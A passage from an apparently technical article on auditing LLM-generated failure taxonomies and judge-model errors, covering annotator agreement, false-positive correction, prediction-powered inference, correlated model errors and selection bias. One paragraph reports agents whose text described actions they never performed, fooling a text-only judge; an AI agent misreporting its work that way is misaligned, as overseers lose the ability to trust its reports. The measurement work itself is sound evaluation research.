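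Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows missing answers, so not every rater has to judge every failure. For ratings on a scale, it can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

These measures are harder to use when a failure can belong to several categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because one failure can have several interacting causes. If one annotator marks a failure "ignores daylight-saving time" and "gives the wrong date", and another marks only the second, a measure that requires identical lists counts this as complete disagreement. The usual remedy is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. The separate kappas also show which descriptions people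 cannot apply consistently.

### People and automatic labels

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a large model the mistakes that smaller models typically make, so it needs reliable labels for those mistakes. GPT-4o-mini gave each wrong answer to a set of mathematics questions up to five labels from a fixed list, which included "arithmetic sign error" and "problem misinterpretation". People then labelled 100 of the examples. Kappa was 0.74 between GPT-4o-mini and the human labels and 0.80 between humans. Two other language models agreed with GPT-4o-mini about as well.

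Agreement between people sets a rough upper limit on how well a model can match their labels. In this audit, GPT-4o-mini comes close to that limit, and the gap of 0.06 on 100 examples could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues do not report how many annotators they used, how the annotators were trained, or how they calculated kappa for examples with several labels. The result is also little evidence that the list contains the right categories. If the annotators chose from the same list, as seems likely, they could agree perfectly even if it omitted the most important kind of mistake.

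A high kappa isn't always the right target. Wu and colleagues tried lists of 8, 20 and 45 categories in their method, and the model they were helping had an average accuracy of 58.7%, 59.9% and 59.3% respectively. The list of 20 worked best, though it beat the list of 8 by only 1.2 points. People would probably have agreed most on the list of 8, because broad categories leave fewer borderline cases.

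Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, audited labels that came from fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules classified wrong answers to questions about supplied passages by comparing the passages a model cited with those that contained the answer. For example, citing none of the right passages was a "localization" failure, and citing only some of them was a "selection" failure.

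Two annotators, one of them Xia, independently sorted 300 failures into six categories without seeing the rules' labels. They agreed on 213 failures, or 71.0%, with a kappa of 0.588. After a further blind review settled the other 87, the rules matched the final human labels on 154 failures, or 51.3%, with a kappa of 0.355. Comparing the annotators' 71.0% with the rules' kappa of 0.355 would overstate the gap, because percentage agreement and kappa are different measures.

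Both kappas correct for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label appeared. The annotators' label counts imply a chance agreement of 29.6%, so their kappa is (0.710 − 0.296)/(1 − 0.296) = 0.588. The rules' labels were spread more evenly and would have matched the final labels 24.5% of the time by chance, so their kappa is (0.513 − 0.245)/(1 − 0.245) = 0.355.

The rules labelled 74 failures "integration", meaning that the model cited the right passages but failed to combine them. The final human labels include only 16 such failures. Even if the rules found all 16, their other 58 integration labels were wrong. Integration labels therefore account for at least 58 of the 146 mismatches, or about 40%.

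The written definitions probably explain this because they overlap. "Integration" covers answers that cite mostly the right passages but are still wrong. "Conversion" covers answers whose cited passages support the correct answer but which give the wrong value, name or format. An answer with perfect citations and a wrong number fits both. The annotators put far more failures under conversion (136 and 120) than under integration (30 and 18). Merging the two categories, or defining the border between them, might help more than improving the rules.

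Xia uses the automatic labels only to describe groups of failures, not as the truth about any single failure. That works when mistakes cancel out, as they may for localization, where the rules counted 74 failures and people counted 81. The mistakes almost certainly do not cancel out for integration, where the rules counted more than four times as many failures as people did. In one setting, the rules classed 52.5% of Gemma 3 12B's answers as integration failures. If the same proportion of integration labels were wrong there, most of those answers would belong in other categories.

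### Who the annotators are

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways that teams of language models fail, such as ignoring a role or stopping too early. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that expert annotators identified these failure modes in 150 tasks run on five software frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the taxonomy now covers 1,642 traces (records of what the agents did) from seven frameworks, and a language model labelled the failures in them.

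People who build a taxonomy together are likely to agree on how to apply it, because they remember the traces that led to each mode and the arguments over borderline cases. The written definitions may not include any of this, so the builders' agreement is a weak test of them. Someone who adopts MAST for a different system has only the text. A stronger test would be to give newcomers the definitions, along with traces from a framework the builders never saw, and compare the newcomers' labels with one another and with the experts'. The counts over the 1,642 traces also depend on how well the language model's labels match the experts', which agreement among the experts doesn't measure.

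Training annotators produces a milder form of the same problem. Huang and colleagues gave the five people who judged ProbeLLM's results detailed guidelines and practice examples. This is sensible because it removes disagreements over what the task is. But if the guidelines settle how to read a description, the agreement depends on both, and the developer who receives the list will probably see only the description.

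Some modes are also too rare to test in an ordinary sample. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and found that disobeying the task specification accounted for 11.8%, while withholding information accounted for 0.8%. Three other modes each accounted for between 1.5% and 2.2%. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 150 runs would contain about one case of withheld information. A single kappa over all 14 modes could therefore be high because annotators agree on the common ones, even if nobody can apply the definitions of the rare ones. To collect about 30 cases of withheld information, annotators would have to read about 3,750 runs. The analyst could instead select likely cases, but kappa would then no longer describe a typical sample.

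### Rating a description

People can also rate a description instead of applying it. Huang and colleagues showed annotators several representative failures from one ProbeLLM cluster and a language model's description of the cluster. The annotators scored the description from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (whether the failures supported it), specificity (whether it named a mechanism instead of something generic) and usefulness (whether it would help someone diagnose or repair the model). The average scores were 4.27 for faithfulness, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness.

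These are good scores, but they can't be used to answer any of the three questions about agreement, because no annotator used a description to pick out failures. The averages also don't show how far the annotators agreed. Huang and colleagues call such results "human agreement rates", but an average of 4.27 can come from five people who all gave about 4 or from a mix of 3s and 5s. Krippendorff's alpha would distinguish these cases, but Huang and colleagues do not report it or any similar measure for the ratings.

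The larger weakness is that a rater who sees only supporting examples cannot notice that a description is too broad. If the assistant in the invented example fails only on conversions that change the date, a rater who sees five such failures could reasonably give a high faithfulness score to "conversions that change the date", "converting times between time zones" and "errors about times and dates". The last may get a lower specificity score because it is the vaguest, but the rater cannot tell from these examples which of the other two is right.

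For larger clusters, the model that wrote ProbeLLM's descriptions saw nearby correct answers as well as failures, which could show where a description stops applying. Huang and colleagues' instructions for the human ratings mention only failures and descriptions, so the raters apparently had less evidence about those limits than the model did.

Showing raters representative failures hides the opposite mistake too, because those failures may share an error that the rest of the cluster lacks. Raters also cannot easily check a claimed cause, such as the copied templates to which ProbeLLM attributed faulty database designs. Such a description could be specific but wrong, and raters could not tell from the failures alone.

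A fairer test replaces the rating with a sorting task. The rater receives the description and a shuffled mix of random cluster members, the nearest failures outside the cluster and the nearest correct answers, and marks each item the description fits. In the invented example, if a rater marks 9 of 10 members and 8 of 10 outside failures, the description fits the cluster but does not separate it from its neighbours. The rater should not mark the correct answers if the description is of an error, but should often mark them if it is of a kind of input, such as "converting times between time zones". Marked correct answers then show that the assistant can handle some inputs of that kind.

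If the analyst prefers ratings, an easy control is to show some raters the description of a neighbouring cluster instead of the right one. If the wrong description still scored 4.0 for faithfulness, a 4.27 for the right one would mean little. Huang and colleagues' procedure included an option to show raters a simple baseline description beside ProbeLLM's and ask which was better, but they report no results for that comparison.

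### Starting from human notes

Some practitioners would avoid much of this by having people write the categories. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, argues that a team should build its taxonomy from human review "instead of asking an LLM to invent one". He calls it a common mistake to write a list of criteria before looking at any data. He recommends reading records of what the system did and annotating the errors.

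Someone who knows the product can tell which distinctions matter for a repair, and may notice a bad answer that the judge model passed. Reading the failures first also guards against a problem with model-written lists, which can contain categories that would appear whatever the failures were, although people bring their own expectations too. But one reader's notes don't establish agreement. Xia's two annotators had six defined categories and still differed on 29% of the failures, so a second person should apply the categories before anyone relies on them.

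The main drawback is time. Husain calls this the most human-intensive part of evaluation. He gives no figures for the time it takes, and he sells a course on the subject, so his account is better evidence of how practitioners work than of what they gain. In the invented example, one person would need 50 hours to read all 1,000 flagged failures at an assumed three minutes each. Two people who each read the same 100 would need 10 hours in total.

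Husain describes a tool that reduces the work by having an AI agent update the list of categories and check earlier records for each new pattern while a person annotates. The tool also uses the labels so far to choose which records the person reads next. This probably finds new kinds of failure faster than random reading, but it makes the annotated records a biased sample. If the tool keeps choosing time-zone failures, they could account for 20 of the first 100 notes but only 5% of all failures, so the notes cannot show how common each category is. If the annotator sees the agent's categories while working, the notes are also no longer an independent check on those categories.

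Reading a small random sample before anyone has seen the clusters avoids both problems, but it can miss small categories. A sample of 100 from the 1,000 invented failures would contain about five from the time-zone cluster on average, enough to suggest the category. It would have about a 28% chance of containing none from a cluster of 12. The clustering program processes every failure, so it can find such a cluster, and people can then spend their time separating its members from its nearest neighbours.

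## Errors of the judge model

The checks on coherence, stability and agreement all rely on the judge model's decisions about which answers are failures. Separating a cluster from its neighbours doesn't help a developer if the assistant answered most of the cluster's prompts correctly. Judge models make mistakes, and so do the language models that describe, sort and grade the failures afterwards.

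### Where the errors enter

A judge can flag a correct answer as a failure or pass a wrong one. Wrongly flagged answers with no common cause mostly end up as noise points or stray members of clusters, but those that share a cause lie close together in the embedding and can form their own cluster. A wrong pass keeps a failure out of every cluster, so a judge that passes most failures of one kind can prevent a real cluster from forming, and readers cannot tell from the finished list that a cluster is missing.

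Errors can also come from the model that writes an account of each failure. In ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2 both judges the answers and writes these accounts. If the model has to explain what is wrong with a correct answer, it will probably produce an explanation anyway. It is likely to use a stock phrase such as "does not account for daylight-saving time", and similar phrases get similar embeddings. When the answer really is wrong, the model can still attribute the error to the wrong step, which can put the failure in a cluster of failures with a different cause.

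Errors in assigning failures to categories change each category's membership and size. *FailureScope* had a second model, GPT-5.4-nano, label its clusters again. The two models disagreed mostly over whether a cluster showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. The distinction matters because a developer might fix missing knowledge by giving the assistant a reference document. If the assigning model favours one of the two labels, the taxonomy's counts will be biased towards that label.

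A language model that grades finished clusters doesn't change their members, but it can make a weak cluster look sound. It is usually shown the flagged answers and descriptions of their errors, with nothing to suggest that the flags or descriptions are wrong. It may also share tendencies with the model whose work it grades. This is probably true of GPT-5.4-nano, which checked GPT-5.4's cluster names for *FailureScope*.

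Wrong flags do the most damage of these errors, because every later step takes the flag as given.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe how well a judge flags failures. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate $e$ is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. If $r$ is the true failure rate, the flagged rate $f$ combines the failures that the judge catches with the correct answers that it flags by mistake:

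$$f = s\,r + e\,(1-r) = e + (s-e)\,r.$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge flags failures more often than correct answers. A negative estimate means that the flagged rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, either by chance or because the assumed rate is too high.

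In the invented example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and it flagged 10% of the 10,000 answers. The true failure rate is therefore (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 5.9%, or about 588 answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 529 | 59 | 588 |
| Correct answers | 471 | 8,941 | 9,412 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The judge model classifies 94.7% of the answers correctly, yet about 470 of the 1,000 items that went into the clustering program are correct answers. Correct answers outnumber failures by 16 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong flags. The problem grows as assistants improve. If the true failure rate were 2%, the same judge would flag 6.7% of the answers, and 73% of those flags would be wrong.

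Published formulas often look different because they count correct answers instead of failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines "sensitivity" as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (0.95 here) and "specificity" as the share of wrong answers that it rejects (0.90 here). Its formula gives an accuracy of (0.90 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 94.1%, the same result.

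### Putting an interval on the corrected rate

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that people have also labelled. Those estimates are uncertain, and the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance, which in terms of failures is

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+r^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}+(1-r)^2\,\dfrac{e(1-e)}{m_0}}{(s-e)^2},$$

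where $n$ is the number of judged answers, $m_1$ the number of labelled failures and $m_0$ the number of labelled correct answers. The denominator shows why a poor judge is so costly. If $s$ and $e$ are close together, the division magnifies every error in the numerator.

Suppose people had labelled 100 failures and 100 correct answers in the invented example. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 11%. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, it runs from 0% to 10%. About 97% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, because the judge wrongly flagged only five of the 100 correct answers. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample to learn which kind of label narrows the interval most. Here, most of the labelled examples should be correct answers.

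With an interval this wide, it may be better to estimate the rate without the judge. Human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers would give an interval of about ±3.3 points on their own, and about ±3.7 points if they were used to correct the judge's flagged rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None of the seven was more precise than human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was more precise. Even if the judge isn't used to estimate the rate, it is still needed to find the failures among 10,000 answers.

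Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of both sources. In the refined version, PPI++, the estimate starts from the human labels and moves part of the way towards the judge's view of the whole log:

$$\hat r=\bar y+\lambda\,(f-f_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample, $f_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's flagged rate on that sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the analyst chooses to reduce the variance. In the invented example, suppose people find 12 failures among 200 random answers (6%), and the judge flags 24 of the 200 (12%). The judge flagged only 10% of the whole log, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the log. The best weight is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 6% + 0.52 × (10% − 12%) ≈ 5.0%, with an interval of roughly ±2.5 points. When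 the judge is bad, the best weight is close to 0, and the estimate is close to $\bar y$, the rate from the human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the log. Suppose the analyst had built a calibration set that was half failures, to study the judge. The judge would flag 47.5% of it, 2.5 points below the true 50%. The original form of the method adds that difference to the flagged rate for the log, which gives 12.5%, more than twice the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias because it uses only the judge's error rates within failures and within correct answers, which do not depend on the proportion of failures in the sample.

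Their experiments support reporting corrected intervals. They simulated a judge that rejected 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of correct ones. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was close to one of a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six models won in Chatbot Arena. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of cases. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they were not very informative.

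### How uneven errors make a cluster

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same wherever the analyst applies them. Suppose the invented judge applies daylight saving time even to places that don't observe it, such as Phoenix. It then flags many correct time-zone conversions as errors, so its false-positive rate on time-zone prompts is 0.20 instead of 0.05.

The judge flagged 50 of the 200 time-zone prompts, or 25%. With the right false-positive rate, the true failure rate is

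$$\frac{0.25-0.20}{0.90-0.20}\approx 7.1\%.$$

The assistant failed on about 14 time-zone questions, and the judge caught 13 of these failures. The other 37 members of the time-zone cluster are correct answers. The assistant's failure rate is only slightly higher on time zones (7.1%) than on the whole log (5.9%).

Using the log-wide false-positive rate gives (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 23.5%, or 47 failures. This estimate is more than three times too high, even though it includes a correction that the raw 25% lacks.

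The cluster would still pass the checks in the previous sections, although what most of its members have in common is the judge's mistake. The judge describes nearly the same error for all 37 correct answers, so the silhouette is high. Runs with new seeds, samples and settings all reuse the same verdicts, so the cluster reappears. In an intruder test, annotators who see the answer the judge treated as correct will pick out the intruder, a time-zone failure of another kind.

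Real judges vary by this much or more. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models grade two smaller models' answers to maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He measured each judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus false-positive rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.

| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
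|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges did worse in biology than in maths, and how well they did in biology depended heavily on which model's answers they were grading. Mistral Large's grades for Gemma 3's biology answers were barely distinguishable from random guessing.

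Fiedler then estimated the difference in accuracy between the two smaller models. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points that lay entirely in the wrong direction. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 3 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true gap.

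In maths, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, although it was actually 0.3 points ahead. This happened even though the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance. Fiedler concludes that a small measured difference in J is necessary for sharing error rates but does not make it safe. His detailed comparison covers two judges, two models and two subjects, so it can't establish how often such errors occur.

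Fiedler's concern is error rates measured on one model and applied to another. A developer who applies log-wide error rates to a single cluster has a similar problem, because the judge's error rates can differ between subjects, and the formula magnifies the mismatch in the same way. Estimating a separate false-positive rate for each category is sound in principle but needs many labels. If people labelled 40 correct time-zone answers and found that the judge had flagged 8 of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 10% to 35%. The formula would put the true failure rate for time zones at about 18% if the false-positive rate were 10%, and below zero if it were 35%. For a category of 200 prompts, it is better to read the members than to use the formula.

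### Auditing the members of a cluster

In a cluster audit, a person checks a random sample of members against the stated standard and counts how many are true failures. Suppose an analyst draws 30 of the 50 members of the time-zone cluster and confirms 8. The observed share is 27%. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion that behaves well in small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

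where $\hat p$ is 8/30, $n$ is 30 and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 14% to 44%. Even at the top of the interval, most members of the cluster are correct answers.

The audit also gives a rough failure rate for the category. If 14% to 44% of the cluster are true failures, it contains 7 to 22 of them. If the judge catches 90% of time-zone failures, the 200 prompts contain about 8 to 25 failures, a rate of 4% to 12%. The log-wide rate of 5.9% lies inside that range, so the audit provides no evidence that the assistant is unusually bad at time zones.

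For a cluster this small, the interval is wider than it needs to be, because the analyst has already read most of the members. The analyst confirmed 8 failures and left 20 members unread, so the cluster contains between 8 and 28 failures. Reading those 20 would take an hour at three minutes each and would remove the sampling uncertainty. Sampling makes more sense when a cluster has several hundred members.

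The auditor should work out or look up the correct answer without seeing the judge's verdict or its account of the error. A plausible account ("ignores daylight-saving time in Phoenix") can persuade a hurried reader who does not know whether Phoenix changes its clocks. The sample should also include some time-zone answers that the judge passed, so that the auditor does not know which answers the judge flagged. A time-zone database would settle most of these answers. In less factual categories, a second person should read the same sample, because people also disagree about failures. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and leave disagreement between people to future work, so their intervals are too narrow where people often differ.

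Comparing the cluster with the whole flagged set makes the result easier to interpret. In the invented example, about 53% of all flagged items are true failures, so a random sample of 30 from the whole set should contain about 16 true failures. The sample from the time-zone cluster contains 8, which suggests that the judge is especially unreliable there. If both samples had contained 16, the judge's errors would look evenly spread, and the analyst could remove the false members and keep the cluster.

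A false cluster helps the analyst find a fault in the judge. The analyst can give the judge a time-zone database or a corrected instruction, run it again on all 200 prompts, and recluster the failures. If the analyst deleted the cluster without fixing the judge, the same wrong flags would appear in next month's log.

An audit of flagged answers can't find failures the judge missed. Suppose the log also contains 200 prompts about counting working days, and the assistant gets 50 (25%) of them wrong. If the judge makes the same counting mistakes as the assistant, it might flag only 10 of the 50. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 150 correct answers, it would flag about 18 of the 200 prompts, or 9%. The category would look slightly better than the log as a whole, although the assistant fails four times as often there as in the whole log.

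Reading 30 answers from each category that matters to the product, whether the judge passed or failed them, is a more efficient way to find such a gap than reading randomly chosen passes. The judge missed about 59 failures among 9,000 passed answers, so a random sample of 200 passes would contain one or two of these. Among 30 answers to working-day prompts, an auditor would expect to find seven or eight failures, of which the judge had flagged one or two.

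### Reference answers and execution records

A judge's error rate depends largely on what it can compare the answer with. Huang and colleagues gave ProbeLLM's judge a reference answer for every question and asked their five annotators whether each of the tested model's answers was correct. The annotators agreed with the judge every time.

Huang and colleagues do not state how many answers the annotators checked, and perfect agreement is stronger evidence when that number is larger. With no disagreements in $n$ independent cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which is 10% for 30 answers and 1% for 300. The task was also fairly easy, since both the judge and the annotators could compare each answer with the reference.

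A wrong reference answer would mislead both of them in the same way. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues showed annotators questions with their reference answers and the evidence behind them. The references scored 0.936 on average for correctness, and 93.6% of the questions counted as answerable. If 6.4% of references are wrong, a run of 500 questions contains about 32 wrong references, and the judge will mark correct answers to those questions as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 300 failures, so up to a tenth of them could come from wrong references. The share could be larger for a stronger model with fewer true failures.

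ProbeLLM's search may make this worse, because it writes close variants of questions that have led to failures. If the model that writes the questions has a fact wrong, the variants will often repeat the mistake in their reference answers. When the tested model answers one of these variants correctly, that counts as another failure and leads to more trials. The false failures would then form a dense group, which is what HDBSCAN is designed to find. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the wrong references were scattered or concentrated, but reading each cluster's reference answers would show this.

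Training a model on a false cluster can also do harm. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the failures that ProbeLLM had found, with GPT-5.2 again deciding which answers earned a reward. Accuracy rose on failure-prone questions and stayed about the same on general benchmarks. But if some references were wrong, part of that gain could come from models learning to repeat the mistakes. An evaluation that uses references from the same source can't distinguish this from real improvement.

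Judges do much worse when they have nothing to check an answer against. In one set of agent tests, *FailureScope* found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between the success rate that a language model judge reported and the rate at which the actions were carried out. The judge saw only the agent's text, which described actions the agent had never performed. A record of what the program executed was enough to show whether an action had taken place.

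Such a record can't replace the judge everywhere, since no program can decide whether an apology sounds sincere. Programs that check answers also contain faults, as the suspicious MBPP results in *FailureScope* suggest. But many failures in the invented log are on prompts whose answers a program can check, including time conversions and item counts. Using the program for those prompts and the judge for the rest would prevent the false time-zone cluster.

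### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Checking one judge against other language models costs much less than human labelling. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, a study of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows by connecting components. They collected 8,766 issue reports and 1,368 discussion threads and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify them. It labelled 8.3% of the issue reports as describing incompatible components that the program had allowed users to connect.

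Ma and colleagues computed these figures without having people relabel any reports. As a check, they had four other models, three from different developers, relabel 1,583 of the items. On the issue reports, Cohen's kappa between each model's labels and the original labels was between 0.71 and 0.81. The share of incompatibility reports was higher than 8.3% in some models' labels and lower in others', and in a consensus of two models it was within one percentage point of 8.3%.

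These results show that the classification does not depend on the quirks of one model. They would also be good evidence that it is correct if the models made their mistakes independently. But suppose all five models tended to read a vague complaint about a bad image as an incompatibility, with a shared false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 0.90. The true share of incompatibility reports would then be (0.083 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 6.1%, and about a third of the flagged reports would not describe incompatibilities. The models would still agree with one another. A few hundred human labels could reveal this kind of error, but additional models might make it too.

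Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. For one collection of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would coincide a third of the time, but the models' mistakes coincided substantially more often. At the extreme, two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing a weak panel of judges with a strong one reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing verdicts.

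*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same tendency in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions, and the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The mean for the models was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

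A short calculation shows how little a panel with such correlations adds. If $k$ forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging them leaves a fraction

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

of the variance of a single forecaster's error. Three independent forecasters would leave a third. With $\rho = 0.77$, three models leave 85%, so the panel is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Forecasting and multiple-choice questions are different tasks from grading, so the figure for judges could be higher or lower. But a judge that has to work out the right answer for itself will probably make the same mistakes that it would make when answering the question, so there is little reason to expect independence.

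In the invented example, the analyst could give the 50 members of the time-zone cluster to a second judge from another developer. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 12 of the 13 true failures and 7 of the 37 correct answers. It will confirm only 19 of the 50, and the analyst will know that something is wrong. If the second judge also wrongly applies daylight saving time to Phoenix, it might flag 30 of the 37 correct answers and so confirm 42 of the 50. This would look like strong support for the cluster, even though about three quarters of its members are not failures.

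A second judge is still useful for choosing what people should read, because a disagreement means that at least one of the judges is wrong. Analysts often send only the disagreements to a person, which saves time but leaves the shared errors in place. Here, a person would read the eight members that the second judge passed, remove seven correct answers and keep one true failure. That would leave 43 members in the cluster, 30 of them correct answers. The person would have found most of the problem by reading ten members on which the judges agreed, because about seven would have been correct answers.

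## Why a cluster looks worse in the data it was found in

Even if the judge had made no mistakes and all 50 answers in the time-zone cluster were real failures, the cluster wouldn't show how bad the assistant is at time zones. The program clustered only failures, so every cluster it returns has a failure rate of 100%, no matter how good the assistant is.

### Counting the successes

The useful failure rate is the share of all prompts fitting the category's description that the assistant answers incorrectly. The invented log holds 200 time-zone prompts, and the assistant failed on 50 of them, so the rate is 25%. Ranking clusters by their number of failures partly ranks topics by how often people ask about them. The counting cluster has only 40 members, but if the log holds 160 prompts about long lists, the assistant fails on those at the same rate.

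To find the denominator, a person or a language model has to apply the description to all 10,000 prompts. They should see only the prompts, because a reader who knows which answers failed may be more willing to count those prompts as matches. The failure rate also depends on how strictly the reader interprets the description. A loose reading might include 400 prompts with 60 failures (15%), and a strict one 120 prompts with 45 failures (37.5%).

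Filtering tasks before clustering can remove successes from the denominator of a cluster's failure rate. *FailureScope* clustered only its 1,253 hard tasks, 836 of which all four frontier models had failed, and left out the 1,411 that all four had passed. Any failure rate for these models within a cluster is therefore too high an estimate for tasks of that kind.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by grouping all the questions in a benchmark before looking at any results. A language model names the capability each question requires, k-means repeatedly splits the questions by the embeddings of those names, and a language model describes each group. The resulting tree runs from the whole benchmark down to single questions, and its groups include questions the tested model got right as well as those it got wrong. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1%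 on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that uses trigonometry.

A model often does no worse than average on a cluster of similar examples. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) ran k-means on all the examples in two data sets as a baseline for their own method. The clusters were large, and the model's errors were on average hardly more serious inside them than outside. If you cluster only failures, every cluster looks like a weakness, even when the model does no worse than average on similar examples.

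### Picking the worst of fifty groups

Counting the successes is not enough if the analyst then picks out the worst groups. In another invented case, an analyst divides 1,000 prompts into 50 groups of 20, and the assistant's true failure rate is 10% in every group. A group will show two failures on average. The chance that it shows five or more is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{20}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{20-j}\approx 0.043.$$

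About two of the 50 groups will therefore have an observed failure rate of 25% or higher, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.957^50 ≈ 89%. If the analyst sorts the groups by failure rate, these groups that scored high by chance come first. The top group has about 5.5 failures on average, or 27%, but the assistant would fail only about twice on 20 fresh prompts of the same kind.

An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this bias. For a group with 5 failures in 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they search trial data for patients harmed by a treatment. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this the "winner's curse", in which the search reports a subgroup because its estimated effect is extreme, so the estimate is biased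 towards the extreme and the usual interval contains the true effect less often than it should.

The curse also affects real weaknesses. Suppose 45 of the 50 groups have a true failure rate of 10% and the other five have 30%. Of the groups that show five or more failures, about four will be truly bad and two will be ordinary. Together they show a failure rate of about 32%, but on fresh prompts it would be about 23%. Part of the drop comes from the ordinary groups. The rate for the bad groups also falls, from 34% to 30%, because some of them reached five failures partly by chance.

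Results vary most in small groups, so small groups tend to top rankings by effect size. Chung and colleagues list some of the groups their methods found in census data on 30,000 people, where a model predicted income. The listed group with the largest effect had five members. Chung and colleagues had left out their significance test for that part of the experiments.

Selection can also happen without a ranking. An analyst who tries "time zones", "time zones in the Pacific" and "Pacific flights that cross midnight", and keeps the phrase with the highest failure rate, has selected the worst of three groups. A model that writes the cluster's description makes a similar selection when it adjusts the phrase until nearby successes no longer fit.

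### Measuring on a held-out half

The simplest remedy is to split the log before looking for clusters. The analyst finds and describes the clusters in one half, then measures their failure rates in the other. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the new rates are fair estimates for the whole log.

In the invented example, suppose each half has 100 time-zone prompts, and the assistant fails on 30 in the discovery half and 20 in the held-out half. The fair estimate is the held-out rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 29%. An ordinary group with a failure rate of 10% would have 20 or more failures in 100 only about 0.2% of the time, so time zones still look worse than average.

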